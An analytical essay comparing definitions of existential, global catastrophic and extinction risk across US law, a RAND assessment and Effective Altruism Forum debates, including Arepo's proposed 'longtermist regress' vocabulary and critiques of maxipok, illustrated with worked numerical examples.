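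The Act also defines a combined term, "global catastrophic and existential threats". Its examples include nuclear war, supervolcanoes, severe pandemics, asteroid or comet impacts, abrupt climate change and dangers from new technologies.

The U.S. Senate's *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022) contains both the bill that Senator Rob Portman and three colleagues introduced in June and the version that a committee reported in December. Congress changed the wording of all three definitions between the two versions.

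| Term | June bill | Committee version | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risk | "the risk of human extinction" | The potential for an outcome that would result in extinction | Same as the committee version |
| Global catastrophic risk | Events that could significantly harm, set back or destroy civilisation at the global scale | Same as the June bill | Omits "destroy" |
| Global catastrophic and existential threats | Threats of significant harm to civilisation at the global scale, of its destruction, or of extinction | Same as the June bill | Threats of systemic failure or destruction of critical infrastructure, or of significant harm to civilisation |

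Dropping "destroy" changes little, because anything that destroys civilisation also harms it. The changes to "global catastrophic and existential threat" matter more. In the bill, the term covered both human extinction and worldwide harm to civilisation, as its name suggests. The law's definition of the term no longer mentions extinction, although an event that killed everyone would still count as significant harm. It also leaves out "at the global scale" and adds critical infrastructure, which another federal law defines as systems and assets vital to the United States. Read literally, the definition includes a cyberattack that brings down the American power grid and leaves the rest of the world unharmed, even though such an attack would pose neither a global catastrophic risk nor an existential risk as the Act defines them.

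A permanent, bloodless dystopia fits the Act badly. If a single government took over the world without violence and could never lose power, this would not be an existential catastrophe in the Act's sense, because nobody would die. It could be a global catastrophe, because that definition requires harm to civilisation but not deaths, and a harsh dictatorship would surely qualify. A desired dystopia, which most people favour, is harder to place. Its economy may be thriving, and it may never "set back" civilisation if it only prevents further progress, so an official could reasonably conclude that the Act doesn't cover it at all. Even the harsh dictatorship would be in the same category as a disaster from which the world recovers in twenty years, because the Act has no category for permanent losses short of extinction.

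One way around this is to argue that the totalitarian takeover in Cotton-Barratt and Ord's supervolcano example resulted in extinction, even though extinction came thousands of years later. The Act leaves room for this argument because it refers to an outcome that "would result in" extinction without saying how soon. But the Act asks for an assessment of the next 30 years, so its assessors are unlikely to reason this way.

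The narrow definition suits the Act's purpose, which is mostly emergency planning. The U.S. Code lists the basic needs the government must plan for, including food, water, shelter, sanitation and public safety. An emergency agency can store food for a volcanic winter, but it can do very little about a world that has permanently adopted the wrong values.

### How RAND applied the definitions

The Department of Homeland Security turned to RAND, a research organisation that runs one of the department's analysis centres, for the first assessment. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) quoted the Act's definitions and compared them with wider ones. These included Bostrom's, Ord's, and one from a paper for the United Nations disaster-reduction office, which covers events "leading to either human extinction or the irreversible end of development".

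The RAND team did not keep strictly to the Act. On the same page as its definition, they wrote that existential risk involves a "permanent, unrecoverable end of human potential", which is much closer to Bostrom's meaning. They also noted that people disagree about what counts as extinction. One definition is the forecasting tournament's threshold of 5,000 people. Some writers ask whether humanity would continue if everyone became a digital mind, or if a powerful force took away everyone's free will. Somebody who thinks human life requires free choice could call the loss of free will extinction, even if nobody died. Restricting "existential" to extinction therefore doesn't settle every argument about dystopias, because some become arguments about what "humanity" means.

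To allow for these disagreements, Willis and colleagues assessed each danger by four kinds of consequence:

- mortality;
- ecosystem instability, meaning damage to the natural systems that people depend on;
- societal instability, meaning disruption of economies and governments;
- reduced human capability, meaning a loss of such things as bodily health, relationships with others and control over one's surroundings.

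A dystopia that killed no one would fall mainly under reduced human capability. The RAND team argued that deaths alone are a poor test of catastrophe, since an event that killed relatively few people could still bring civil society "to a grinding halt". But they found reduced capability the hardest of the four categories to define, because it raises the question of what it means to be human, and they did not try to measure it precisely.

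Their scale for how long damage lasts stops at "centuries or more", so a dictatorship that lasts 300 years gets the same rating as one that lasts 300 million. A separate diagram divides direct effects into non-catastrophic effects, catastrophes, the collapse of civilisation, and extinction, and then shows paths from these to humanity's recovery or to permanent loss. The diagram therefore covers everything in Ord's wider category, but has no single name for it.

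Willis and colleagues had high confidence in only two parts of the diagram: that extinction would be permanent, and that people can recover from events that are not catastrophic. They had medium confidence in their understanding of how people recover from catastrophes, and low confidence in the rest. They also warned that it is hard to know in advance whether people would survive or recover from a particular disaster, and so whether the risk is existential. RAND's page for the *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* says the report estimates likelihoods only where feasible.

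The Act's definition still makes some questions easier to answer. In *Global Existential Risks*, Roger Pielke Jr. (2024) applied it to RAND's findings and concluded that climate change is not an existential risk. He quoted RAND's finding that no published study had suggested warming could cause a single event that would kill a quarter of the population, and that even a century of cumulative losses would not reach that level. These findings are good evidence that climate change is unlikely to cause extinction in the period RAND considered.

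RAND's evidence is weaker on existential risk in the wider sense. Greaves's examples include climate change that permanently reduces the number of people the Earth can support, which could happen without any sudden mass death. Pielke also quoted the RAND team's statement that "any one mechanism" of climate damage might not amount to a global catastrophe, which leaves open whether several together would. Two people could therefore accept all of RAND's evidence and still disagree about whether climate change is an existential risk, if one means extinction and the other a permanent loss of potential.

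The Act has not settled how American officials use the word. Pielke noted that the president and several federal agencies had called climate change an existential threat, and RAND's report cites a defence secretary who did the same.

### The argument from moral disagreement

RAND had to apply a definition that Congress had chosen, but a user of the Effective Altruism Forum gave a moral argument for separating extinction from the rest of Bostrom's category. The user argued that most ethical views give people a reason to prevent extinction, while the importance of preventing a loss of "desirable future development" depends on what kind of development is desirable and how desirable it is.

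The user thought that longtermists usually had technological maturity in mind and valued it because it would allow the largest possible number of beings to live well. Only a few moral theories have that aim. One is total utilitarianism, a form of the totalist view. Another is prioritarianism that also counts the welfare of additional people, which is similar but gives extra weight to those who are worse off. Most people accept neither theory. If they hear that the case for reducing "existential risk" depends on filling the universe with happy beings, they may reject that case, even though they already have good reasons to prevent extinction.

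A simple calculation shows what the combined term can hide. Suppose that a project reduces the chance of imminent extinction by one percentage point, and the chance of permanent stagnation at today's standard of living by another. Someone who cares only about people alive today would value the first effect at

$$0.01 \times 8.2 \text{ billion} = 82 \text{ million lives}$$

and might give the second no value at all. If the project's organisers say only that it reduces existential risk by two percentage points, this person can't tell how much of the benefit matters to them.

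The user first called everything in Bostrom's definition besides extinction a "stagnation risk". A commenter replied that people usually worry more about flawed realization, a dismal form of technological maturity. The user agreed that "stagnation risk" was also a bad name, and later suggested four separate categories: extinction, collapse, flawed realization and plateauing. On this version, most moral theories give strong reasons to prevent extinction and collapse, but far fewer give strong reasons to prevent flawed realization and plateauing.

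The four categories are an improvement, but they weaken the case for restricting "existential" to extinction. If the aim is to separate the catastrophes that nearly everyone wants to prevent from those that only some people care about, then collapse and some flawed realizations belong with extinction. For example, a permanent regime that tortures its subjects is terrible on almost any moral view, including views that give no value to creating more happy people. Extinction is also more contested than the proposal implies. People who care only about those alive today would strongly object to a pandemic that killed everyone, but might have little objection if everyone freely chose not to have children.

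The user also underestimated how many people want progress to continue. People can hope that future generations will cure diseases and live under better governments without wanting the population to be as large as possible. The argument is therefore a strong reason to say which kinds of catastrophe a project would prevent, but a weak reason to separate extinction from other catastrophes.

### Critch and "societal-scale risk"

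According to the essay *The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI*, Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, preferred "existential risk" to mean the risk of human extinction, and suggested "societal-scale risks" for other very bad outcomes. People have much more room to argue about which futures are as bad as extinction than about whether humans still exist. Critch's reason was more practical, in that he didn't want people who worked on the other risks to be divided over whether those risks counted as existential.

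Critch had seen a similar problem with "AI safety". Some people worried about extinction had used the phrase as a euphemism, partly because it had been hard to talk about bad outcomes from AI at all. Researchers then began to say that preventing self-driving car crashes was "not really AI safety", which made little sense to anyone who took the phrase literally. Critch proposed "existential safety" for the narrower aim of preserving humanity's existence.

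His argument for a clear definition is good, even though RAND's examples show that extinction has some unclear cases too. It is hard to decide whether digital copies of people are human, but that question doesn't arise when an asteroid kills everyone. By contrast, people would disagree about many ordinary-looking futures if they had to decide which were as bad as extinction.

"Societal-scale" works less well as a name for the rest, because recessions and divisive elections also affect whole societies. The phrase doesn't suggest that the damage could be permanent or as bad as the death of everyone. Someone who takes the risk of a permanent world dictatorship seriously could fairly complain that the new name makes it sound minor.

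### New abbreviations and "doom"

*We Should Give Extinction Risk an Acronym* (Charlie_Guthmann, October 2022) proposed leaving the term "existential risk" unchanged and giving extinction risk a short name. Guthmann suspected that people said "x-risk" when they meant extinction partly because they wanted a short term. Guthmann suggested "e-risk", "d-risk" for death or disappearance, and "a-risk" for annihilation, and noted that the "e" could also stand for "existential".

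The replies showed how easily people confuse the terms. One commenter asked what was wrong with "x-risk", since it was already well established. Greg Colbourn first said that "x-risk" should "remain" the word for extinction risk, then added that he had fallen into "the original confusion" himself and suggested "x-risk" for extinction risk and "ex-risk" for existential risk. Readers can tell these two terms apart in writing, but they sound the same when spoken.

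Gordon Worley objected to separating extinction risk from existential risk because he thought existential risk already included it. He also thought giving part of a category its own name mostly served to make that part seem more important. Charlie_Guthmann replied that a name could also make something easier to discuss without drawing more attention to it, and doubted that every s-risk or extinction risk was an existential risk. Guthmann's reply is persuasive, because "car crash" is a useful phrase even though every car crash is also an accident, and people don't think it exaggerates the danger of cars.

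Worley's example also showed that "extinction" doesn't specify what would die out. He said people call climate change an extinction risk because it could wipe out many species, and that "existential risk" makes clear that plenty of life would remain. But Guthmann had meant the extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth, and Bostrom's wider category does not require all life to die either. Saying "human extinction" would have prevented the misunderstanding. A one-letter abbreviation would probably have made it worse, which supports another commenter's advice to avoid abbreviations where possible.

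Colbourn also suggested "doom" as a broader word for extinction, any other permanent and drastic loss of potential, and s-risks. "Doom" is short, and unlike "existential" it doesn't suggest that everyone dies. It fits a permanent dictatorship, but it fits a desired dystopia much less well because most people living there would be happy with it. Most people also wouldn't use it for a mostly happy universe with a proportionally small but astronomical amount of suffering. The word also leaves out global catastrophes from which humanity recovers, so it covers only part of what Arepo wanted a common term for.

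"Doom" has since become common in discussions of AI, where people ask one another for their "P(doom)", or probability of a disastrous outcome. Participants in a later LessWrong discussion disagreed about whether "x-risk" and "doom" included a future in which AI controls most of the universe but leaves humans alive and fairly comfortable. One said that most people no longer used "x-risk" in Bostrom's sense, and compared it to "meme", which has drifted far from Richard Dawkins's meaning. The same participant thought this case hardly mattered in practice, because it was very unlikely that an AI could take control and still spare humanity.

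Another participant thought such a future quite plausible, and replied that the meaning of a word shouldn't depend on how likely its users think each outcome is. An example with invented numbers shows why:

| | Extinction | Humans survive but permanently lose control | Good future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Ben | 20% | 1% | 79% |

If "doom" means extinction, Ana and Ben both have a P(doom) of 20%. If it also includes permanent loss of control, Ana's is 50% and Ben's is 21%. Ben's answer hardly changes, so he has little reason to notice that the word is ambiguous. When Ana says "50%", he may conclude that she thinks there is a 50% chance of extinction. Asking for separate probabilities of extinction and of permanent loss of control would avoid this confusion.

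### What the 2025 debate needed

The Effective Altruism Forum held an Existential Choices Debate Week from 17 to 23 March 2025. The debate statement was roughly that, at the margin, reducing the chance of our extinction is better than increasing the value of the futures in which we survive. This comparison required a word that meant only extinction.

Using "existential risk" in the wide sense would have ruined the comparison, because the same project could have counted on both sides. Preventing a permanent dictatorship, for example, reduces existential risk and also improves the futures in which people survive. Comparing extinction with the rest of Bostrom's category would not have worked either, because increasing the value of surviving futures includes making a good future better, which does not involve preventing a catastrophe, as well as preventing dystopias.

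But the organisers could say "extinction" in the statement and keep "existential" in the title as a name for the broader subject, without redefining "existential". The Forum's topic page, Pablo's *Existential catastrophe* (2021), likewise lists the announcement among posts on existential catastrophe. The debate supports distinguishing extinction from the broader subject, which is possible under either definition of "existential".

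### What the wide sense keeps in view

The case for the wide sense is that some losses are about as bad as extinction even though people survive, which is why *Concepts of existential catastrophe* argues for a definition that includes them. Anyone who judges a project only by its effect on extinction can badly underestimate these losses. Suppose that a good future is worth 100, and that a permanent dystopia is worth nothing, the same as extinction. A funder can choose one of two projects:

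| | Extinction | Permanent dystopia | Good future | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither project | 20% | 40% | 40% | 40 |
| Asteroid defence | 10% | 45% | 45% | 45 |
| Preventing dictatorship | 20% | 30% | 50% | 50 |

Asteroid defence halves the chance of extinction, but half of the futures it saves turn into dystopias. Preventing dictatorship doesn't change the chance of extinction, but it does twice as much good. A funder who looked only at extinction would choose asteroid defence. The chance of an existential catastrophe in the wide sense falls from 60% to 55% with asteroid defence and to 50% with preventing dictatorship, so this measure ranks the two projects correctly.

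The numbers are made up, and the ranking depends on treating a dystopia as no better than extinction. Someone who valued the dystopia at 80 would prefer asteroid defence. But a dystopia that mild would not be an existential catastrophe by Ord's standard, because most of the value would remain.

This supports having a wide concept, but it doesn't show that "existential" is the best name for it. A participant in the LessWrong dispute argued for keeping the original meaning because it reminds people to consider humanity's long-term potential. The word is a poor reminder for anyone who takes it to mean only extinction. Another participant said that Bostrom might have chosen a better name, but that the wider category still needed a name.

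The best argument against narrowing the word is that "extinction risk" is already a clear name for the narrow idea. If "existential risk" meant the same thing, the larger category would have to be called "societal-scale risk", "doom" or something new. The change would also make earlier work harder to interpret. Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the coming century at about one in six, and a reader who assumed the new meaning would take this as the chance of human extinction. The American law defines the term, so its own readers avoid that problem, but anyone who compares Ord's estimate with a federal one still has to check which definition each uses.

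## A proposal to replace the categories with changes in expected value

Arepo wanted to stop relying on the categories, whereas reserving "existential" for extinction would move the boundary of only one of them. The October 2022 post that criticised the old names opened a series about how much value humanity would lose in a catastrophe short of extinction. The next post proposed a new vocabulary based on how much an event changes the expected value of the long-term future.

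Arepo had four criteria for good terms. The main concepts should have well-defined formal relationships. A sharp distinction should mark a difference in kind, like that between plants and animals, not one of degree, like that between mountains and hills. Terms should stay close to ordinary usage, and should not bring to mind anything outside their definitions. Arepo accepted that the last two usually conflict, and cared more about the relationships between concepts than about the particular words.

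### The new terms

The broadest term is longtermist regress, meaning any noteworthy fall in the expected value of the long-term future. Its opposite is longtermist progress, and the narrower terms also have positive counterparts. A recession or a failing state counts as regress if it makes the long-term future noticeably worse in expectation. Arepo considered this breadth an advantage because people might do more good by preventing fairly likely, fairly minor setbacks than by preventing rare disasters.

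Regress originally had two subtypes, and one of them, contraction, had subtypes of its own:

- A contraction noticeably lowers the expected number of people who will ever live.
- A fall in average wellbeing noticeably lowers how well those people's lives go.
- A milestone contraction, or milestone catastrophe, is a contraction that sets civilisation back past an achievement that seems essential for reaching astronomical numbers of people.
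- A sub-milestone contraction loses ground without going back past such an achievement.
- Premature extinction is the end of sentient human descendants long before the heat death of the universe.

The milestones include industrial technology and self-sustaining settlements on other planets. A milestone need not be good in itself, and Arepo included the ability to destroy civilisation. Founding a colony in space takes far more energy than steering an asteroid into the Earth, so humanity can hardly gain the ability to settle space without also gaining the ability to destroy civilisation.

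Some combinations of the terms are ugly. MacAskill's "civilisational catastrophe", in which society loses the ability to make most industrial technology, becomes a "preindustrial technological milestone contraction". Arepo admitted choosing consistency over naturalness, but most readers would be better off with "collapse".

### Four events under both vocabularies

| Event | Older categories | Arepo's terms |
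|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | Existential and global | Premature extinction, which is also a milestone contraction |
| A pandemic that kills tens of millions but spares industry | Global | Sub-milestone contraction, if it lowers the expected number of future people |
| A worldwide financial crisis | Global, if losses reach 10 trillion dollars | Sub-milestone contraction, on the same condition |
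| A stable tyranny that spreads through space | Existential, and perhaps suffering | Fall in average wellbeing, together with a technological milestone expansion |

If the world recovers fully from a pandemic that killed tens of millions of people, and the long-term future is no worse, there has been no regress, and Arepo's terms have no name for the event. This omission suits a model of the far future, but a health ministry would still need "global catastrophe" or a similar term.

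For the financial crisis, Arepo gave a rough calculation. Suppose that until humanity settles other planets, each year brings a 0.2% chance of a milestone catastrophe, and that a depression delays settlement by ten years. The delay adds about 2% to the chance of such a catastrophe. If a catastrophe would cut humanity's chance of eventually succeeding by a fifth, the depression costs

$$0.02 \times 0.2 = 0.004,$$

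or 0.4% of the future's expected value. On these numbers, 250 depressions would do as much long-term damage as one extinction. Arepo meant them only to show that an economic setback could belong in the same comparison as extinction.

Arepo thought a permanent tyranny could be much better or much worse than extinction, depending on how oppressive it was. Suppose that humanity has a one in ten chance of settling space, that a settled future would have 1,000 units of population with a wellbeing of 5 each, and that all other futures have negligible value. The expected value is then $0.1 \times 1{,}000 \times 5 = 500$. Then a tyranny takes over and is certain to settle space with the same population. If its subjects have a wellbeing of 0.4, the future is worth 400, and the takeover is a longtermist regress. If they have a wellbeing of 0.6, the future is worth 600, and the takeover is longtermist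 progress, even though everyone will permanently have about an eighth of the wellbeing they could have had. Under Ord's definition, this would probably still be an existential catastrophe, because it rules out a future worth 5,000.

### Regress and trajectory change

Longtermist regress resembles an older idea, trajectory change. *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument* (Beckstead 2013) used that name for slight or significant changes in how the world develops, and gave preventing an existential catastrophe as an extreme example. The EA Forum's *Trajectory change* entry more strictly requires "a persistent change to total value at every point in the long-term future".

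Arepo dropped the entry's requirement that a change affect every point in the future. A disaster that ruined only one distant millennium would not be a trajectory change by the entry's definition, but it would be a regress if the loss were large enough. Arepo thought people could in practice use whichever term they preferred.

People disagree, however, about whether "trajectory change" covers existential catastrophes. In a comment on the EA Forum entry, WilliamKiely asked whether reducing existential risk qualified, and thought that by the entry's definition it did not. He also wanted to call a change that makes people worse off for a few decades but better prepared for existential risks a positive trajectory change, even though it does not improve every point in time. *Past and future trajectory changes* explicitly limits the term to improvements made by means other than preventing existential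 catastrophe. It also requires effects that are extremely long-lasting, are morally significant, and would not have happened a little later anyway.

"Longtermist regress" avoids this dispute, since anything that noticeably lowers expected value counts, whether or not it is an existential catastrophe.

### Why population and wellbeing do not separate

In the original version, every regress was either a contraction or a fall in average wellbeing. A commenter showed that this was false. On trajectory A, the future is certain to contain a population of 3 with an average wellbeing of 3, so it is worth 9. Trajectory B depends on the toss of a fair coin:

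| | Population | Average wellbeing | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, for certain | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| B, heads | 7 | 1 | 7 |
| B, tails | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| B, expected | 4 | 4 | 7 |

Moving from A to B lowers expected value from 9 to 7, so it is a regress. But it is also an expansion, because expected population rises from 3 to 4, and it raises expected average wellbeing.

The two averages multiply to 16, but B is worth only 7, because its large population always comes with low wellbeing and its high wellbeing always comes with a small population. If $P$ is population and $W$ is average wellbeing, then

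$$E[P \times W] = E[P] \times E[W] + \text{Cov}(P, W).$$

The last term, the covariance, is positive if the two quantities tend to be high together and negative if one tends to be high when the other is low. For trajectory B it is −9, so the expected value is $16 - 9 = 7$. Expected value equals the product of the two averages only if the covariance is zero, as it is when population and wellbeing are independent.

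We have no good reason to expect population size and wellbeing to be independent. The tyranny that spreads through space has a huge population and low wellbeing, while a contented civilisation that never leaves the Earth has a small population and high wellbeing. If these are two of the main possibilities, the real future looks a little like trajectory B.

Arepo accepted the point and edited the post. Contraction and falls in average wellbeing became heuristics for thinking about one factor while the other stays about the same or also gets worse. Only progress and regress remained core concepts. The commenter thought the distinction still made sense in thought experiments but might be less useful in practice, unless someone could show that the correlation was weak. Arepo amended the post honestly, but the vocabulary no longer fully serves its purpose. Arepo's first criterion was a set of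 formal relationships, and the move from A to B is now a regress that fits neither of its subtypes.

Arepo doubted that expected value could be split cleanly into simple factors without strong assumptions. One exact way is to divide expected total wellbeing by expected population. For trajectory B this gives $7 \div 4 = 1.75$, so moving from A to B is an expansion with a fall in average wellbeing from 3 to 1.75. But this average also changes when only the population does. If the population after heads were 14 instead of 7, the average would drop to 1.4, although nobody's life would be worse after either result.

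MacAskill ran into a similar difficulty in 2023, when he commented on Ord's *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*. The paper treated the value of the future as the area under a curve showing its value at each moment. MacAskill pointed out that this area equals the curve's average height multiplied by its length, and that the term "existential risk" doesn't distinguish between the two. The length is plausibly all or nothing, since humanity will probably either die out within a thousand years or last for billions, but the average height could be anything from the worst possible to the best. He therefore thought it made sense to focus on drastic changes in length, but not on drastic changes in height. MacAskill's multiplication is exact for any single future. But when it is uncertain which future will happen, multiplying the expected average height by the expected length leaves out their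 covariance, which matters because long futures may be systematically better or worse than short ones.

The exchange also included an example of the confusion over names. Ord had described a 20% existential risk as an 80% chance of survival, and MacAskill objected that people can survive an existential catastrophe. Ord replied that he had meant an 80% chance of surviving "with our potential intact".

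### Whose values the terms assume

A commenter on Arepo's post objected that it seemed to build total utilitarianism into longtermism, which is compatible with many ethical theories. Arepo answered that "wellbeing" was a broad word, and that one could replace "average wellbeing" with "average value" to include other concerns.

That answer deals with people who value things besides wellbeing, such as knowledge or beauty. It doesn't help those who think adding happy people does not make the world better, because for them a contraction need not be a loss. Arepo had complained that "existential catastrophe" favoured the totalist view, but the new vocabulary favours it more openly, since it defines a milestone as a step towards astronomical numbers of people. Only the top concept is neutral, because anyone can ask whether an event lowers the value of the future by their own standards. Beckstead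 had been more careful, writing that the value of trajectory changes "need not depend on changes in the population".

Another commenter noted that if average wellbeing is negative, contraction is good. For example, ten people with a wellbeing of −2 each have a total of −20, but five such people have a total of −10. The commenter also doubted that human extinction must be a contraction, because aliens might use the resources humans would have used, or intelligent life might evolve again on Earth. Arepo called both points reasonable but outside the scope of the series.

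In his comments on Ord's chapter, MacAskill thought one could reasonably hold that there was a 90% chance of another technological species evolving on Earth after human extinction, and a 90% chance of aliens settling the star systems that humans would have settled. If those chances are independent, and either civilisation would be about as good and as large as ours, there is a 99% chance that at least one of them would replace almost everything lost. The expected loss from human extinction would then be only about 1% of what it seems. It would still be premature extinction by Arepo's definition, which mentions only human descendants, but it would hardly be a contraction if "people" includes non-humans.

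### Maxipok and the shape of the future

Whether "existential catastrophe" meets Arepo's criterion about plants and animals is a factual question. If almost all possible futures are either wonderful or nearly worthless, the term marks a natural division. If the value of futures varies continuously, the term relies on an arbitrary cutoff, like calling everything above a certain height a mountain.

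Bostrom's rule of thumb, maxipok, depends on the same question because it ranks actions only by how likely they are to avoid an existential catastrophe.

Recent criticism of the rule has come mainly from Forethought, a research organisation where MacAskill works. Its 2025 essay series, *Better Futures*, divides the value of the future into Surviving, the chance of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century, and Flourishing, the expected value of the future if that loss does not happen. As an invented example, if Surviving is 80% and Flourishing is 10% of the best possible future, the total is 8%. Eliminating the risk would raise the total to 10%, whereas doubling Flourishing would raise it to 16%. In *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, MacAskill (2025) thought that survivors would probably get only a small fraction of what they could have had.

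This split avoids the problem with Arepo's because Flourishing is an average over only the futures in which Surviving succeeds, so multiplying the two gives the exact expected value if a failure is worth nothing. The name "Surviving" is misleading, however, since a population that lives on forever in a worthless world does not count as surviving. The series also leaves out futures that are worse than nothing. Moorhouse, who wrote two of the essays with MacAskill, said in a *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* that this was to keep the argument focused, not because such futures were very unlikely.

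MacAskill and Assadi (2026), in *Beyond existential risk*, attacked maxipok directly. In their example, small terrorist groups have biological weapons that could kill everyone. A strong world government would reduce the risk of extinction this century from 1% to zero, but it would also lock in authoritarian control and make the whole future 5% less valuable. They divided the effect of any action $x$, compared with a baseline $b$, into two parts:

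$$(P_x - P_b)K_b + P_x(K_x - K_b).$$

Here $P$ is the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, and $K$ is the expected value of the future if humanity avoids it. The first part is the action's existential impact and the second is its trajectory impact. If a good future is worth 100 and a catastrophe nothing, the world government scores

$$(1 - 0.99) \times 100 + 1 \times (95 - 100) = 1 - 5 = -4.$$

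Maxipok favours forming the government because the first part is positive, even though the world would be worse off overall. In Arepo's terms, forming the government is a longtermist regress.

Such cases would rarely arise if futures fell into two tight clusters, one very good and one close to worthless, and no action could produce anything in between. MacAskill and Assadi called this claim Dichotomy and considered three arguments for it. One is that any reasonably good civilisation will eventually become nearly as good as possible. They answered that an immortal dictator might learn what is good and not care, or might avoid hearing arguments about what is good.

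Another argument is that there may be a limit to how good a future can be, and that most futures without a catastrophe would come close to it. But there seems to be no limit to how bad a future can be, since a hell ten times as large is plausibly ten times as bad. There are about $10^{22}$ star systems within reach. If a single happy system is already close to the limit, even a tiny chance of a hell that fills them all would make humanity's survival bad in expectation. Then the best action might be to prevent survival, which is the opposite of what maxipok recommends.

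The remaining argument is that the best use of resources may be so much better than any other that only futures devoted to it are worth much. MacAskill and Assadi were agnostic about this, but they argued that even if it is true, different groups may control different parts of space and use them differently. If the groups that make the best use of resources control 30% of them, the future is worth about 30% of the maximum, which is in neither cluster.

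This argument from divided resources is the most persuasive, but it depends on how many groups there are. A commenter on *Against Maxipok*, the forum version of the paper, argued that dividing resources among vast numbers of groups would even out the differences between futures. If each of four equal groups has an independent one in two chance of using its share well, the proportion of resources used well can easily be anywhere from none to all. With 10,000 groups, it will almost always be between 48% and 52%. Most futures in which humanity survives would then be about equally good, and avoiding extinction before the division would again be the main task. The weak point in this reply is its assumption that the groups are independent, since a shift in most people's values before they settled space could move all the groups in the same direction.

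MacAskill and Assadi also rejected the idea that the effects of everything short of an existential catastrophe will eventually disappear. They thought some lasting lock-in of values or power this century was at least as likely as extinction, and that advanced AI might bring it about by making it possible to enforce a constitution indefinitely.

Another commenter objected that a rule of thumb cannot be false, and should be judged by whether it gives better advice than other rules. The commenter also proposed a weaker version of Dichotomy, that most possible lock-ins that lead away from the best outcomes would leave the future less than a tenth as good as it would otherwise have been. Such lock-ins would be existential catastrophes, and maxipok would usually give the right advice about them. The world government example assumes a mild, permanent loss of 5%, but one example cannot show how common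 such losses are. Nobody has evidence that settles this, so Bostrom's category may still be a good approximation even if the strict form of Dichotomy is false.

MacAskill and Assadi suggested that people should work on "grand challenges", events where people's decisions could change the expected value of Earth-originating life by at least 0.1%. This definition is close to the top of Arepo's hierarchy, but uses a number instead of the word "noteworthy". Arepo's imaginary depression, which lowers expected value by 0.4%, would qualify if people's decisions could prevent it.

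### What sharp categories are good for

A category that doesn't match how value varies may still help people work together. In another reply to *Against Maxipok*, a commenter argued that maxipok is easier to coordinate around because it doesn't seem to commit anyone to a particular future. The United States, China and Russia might agree not to end the world, but they would find it much harder to agree on which values or decision procedures to make permanent.

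A participant in the *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (2025) similarly expected a broader coalition to support preventing extinction than to support other changes to the long-term future. MacAskill agreed. He noted that the American government values a statistical life at about 10 million dollars, which implies that Americans alone would pay an enormous amount to avoid extinction. With about 340 million Americans, reducing the risk by one percentage point would be worth

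$$0.01 \times 340 \text{ million} \times \$10 \text{ million} = \$34 \text{ trillion}.$$

This is a strong argument for keeping some sharp categories, but it supports keeping "extinction" much more than "existential catastrophe", because governments that disagree about politics will also disagree about which permanent regimes are dystopias. Arepo's vocabulary keeps premature extinction and the milestone catastrophes as separate terms, so a diplomat could use it to negotiate a treaty against either. "Longtermist regress" would be useless for that, because each side could see the other's victory as an example of it.

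### Whether anyone adopted the vocabulary

One commenter on Arepo's 2022 post strongly believed that the community should start using the new terms, but only Arepo appears to have done so, using "technological milestone catastrophe" again in a later post on *an improved simple model of recurrent catastrophes*. MacAskill and Assadi share Arepo's doubts about treating the future as all or nothing, but they kept "existential catastrophe" and wrote about trajectory impact and grand challenges.

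By October 2025 Arepo had largely gone back to familiar words. *Fruit-picking as an existential risk* (Arepo, 2025) discusses extinction, catastrophe and existential risk, and compares losses in "units of extinction". One unit is the expected value that humanity would lose by dying out today. Arepo approximated that value by the chance of flourishing, meaning spreading to other stars for much of the time the universe remains habitable.

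The calculation starts from the chance of getting through the dangerous period without a collapse, $(1-r)^N$, where $r$ is the risk of collapse each year and $N$ is the number of years needed. With $r = 0.1\%$ and 40 years to go, the chance is about 96%. After a collapse, the survivors would have to start again with poorer ores and less fuel. If this made progress 16 times slower, a period that would have taken 120 years would take 1,920, and the chance of success would be about 15%. The collapse would then cost

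$$\frac{96 - 15}{96} \approx 0.84$$

units of extinction. The slowdown is a guess, and Arepo thought it hard to estimate even to within orders of magnitude. At a slowdown of 1.4 times, the chance after a collapse would be 84%, and the cost would be only about an eighth of a unit.

Arepo wrote that on this view "nothing and everything is an existential risk". Humanity never strictly loses its potential, because survivors can always try again, but each collapse makes success less likely until the chance is close to zero, and a number expresses this decline better than a category does. One reader of the essay struggled to see what a unit of extinction represented. Like Greaves's test for an existential catastrophe, the unit also doesn't work for anyone who thinks that extinction would make no difference to the value of the future.

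## Whether a common term is needed

In a September 2022 comment on MichaelA's post, Arepo wanted a term for "the union of any two of the three circles". The possible pairs are global or existential, existential or suffering, and global or suffering. A term could also cover all three together, although Arepo didn't ask for one.

Arepo most wanted a term for "global or existential", which covers six of the seven regions in Aird's full diagram. The only region left out is suffering catastrophes that are neither global nor existential, such as the universe that is one quarter full of suffering. People who consider every suffering catastrophe existential on ethical grounds could use such a term for the whole diagram.

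In a forum discussion about AI, one participant wished for a short term for anything as bad as the deaths of over a billion people or humanity's loss of control over the future. Other participants suggested "existential catastrophe", "doom", "extinction-level" and "lasting catastrophe". None of these terms fits a war that kills a billion people if the world recovers within a few decades.

### How much the existing words miss

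An invented example shows what a union term would add. Suppose that at most one very large catastrophe will happen this century, with these chances:

| Kind of catastrophe | Chance |
|---|---|
| Global but not existential | 15% |
| Both global and existential | 5% |
| Existential but not global | 1% |

The chance of a global catastrophe is then 20%, and the chance of an existential one is 6%. Adding these would count the 5% twice, so the chance of the union is

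$$20\% + 6\% - 5\% = 21\%.$$

Using "global catastrophe" to mean the union leaves out only 1 of the 21 percentage points of risk. That point is a sixth of all the existential risk, so the omission may justify a new word even though it is small. Using "existential catastrophe" instead leaves out 15 of the 21 points.

In these figures, a bad pandemic counts as much as the end of humanity. If an existential catastrophe is instead $k$ times as bad as one that is only global, total expected harm is proportional to $15 + 6k$. "Existential" covers $6k$ of this, and "global" covers $15 + 5k$.

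| How much worse an existential catastrophe is | Harm covered by "existential" | Harm covered by "global" |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 44% | 93% |
| 15 times | 86% | 86% |
| 100 times | 98% | 84% |

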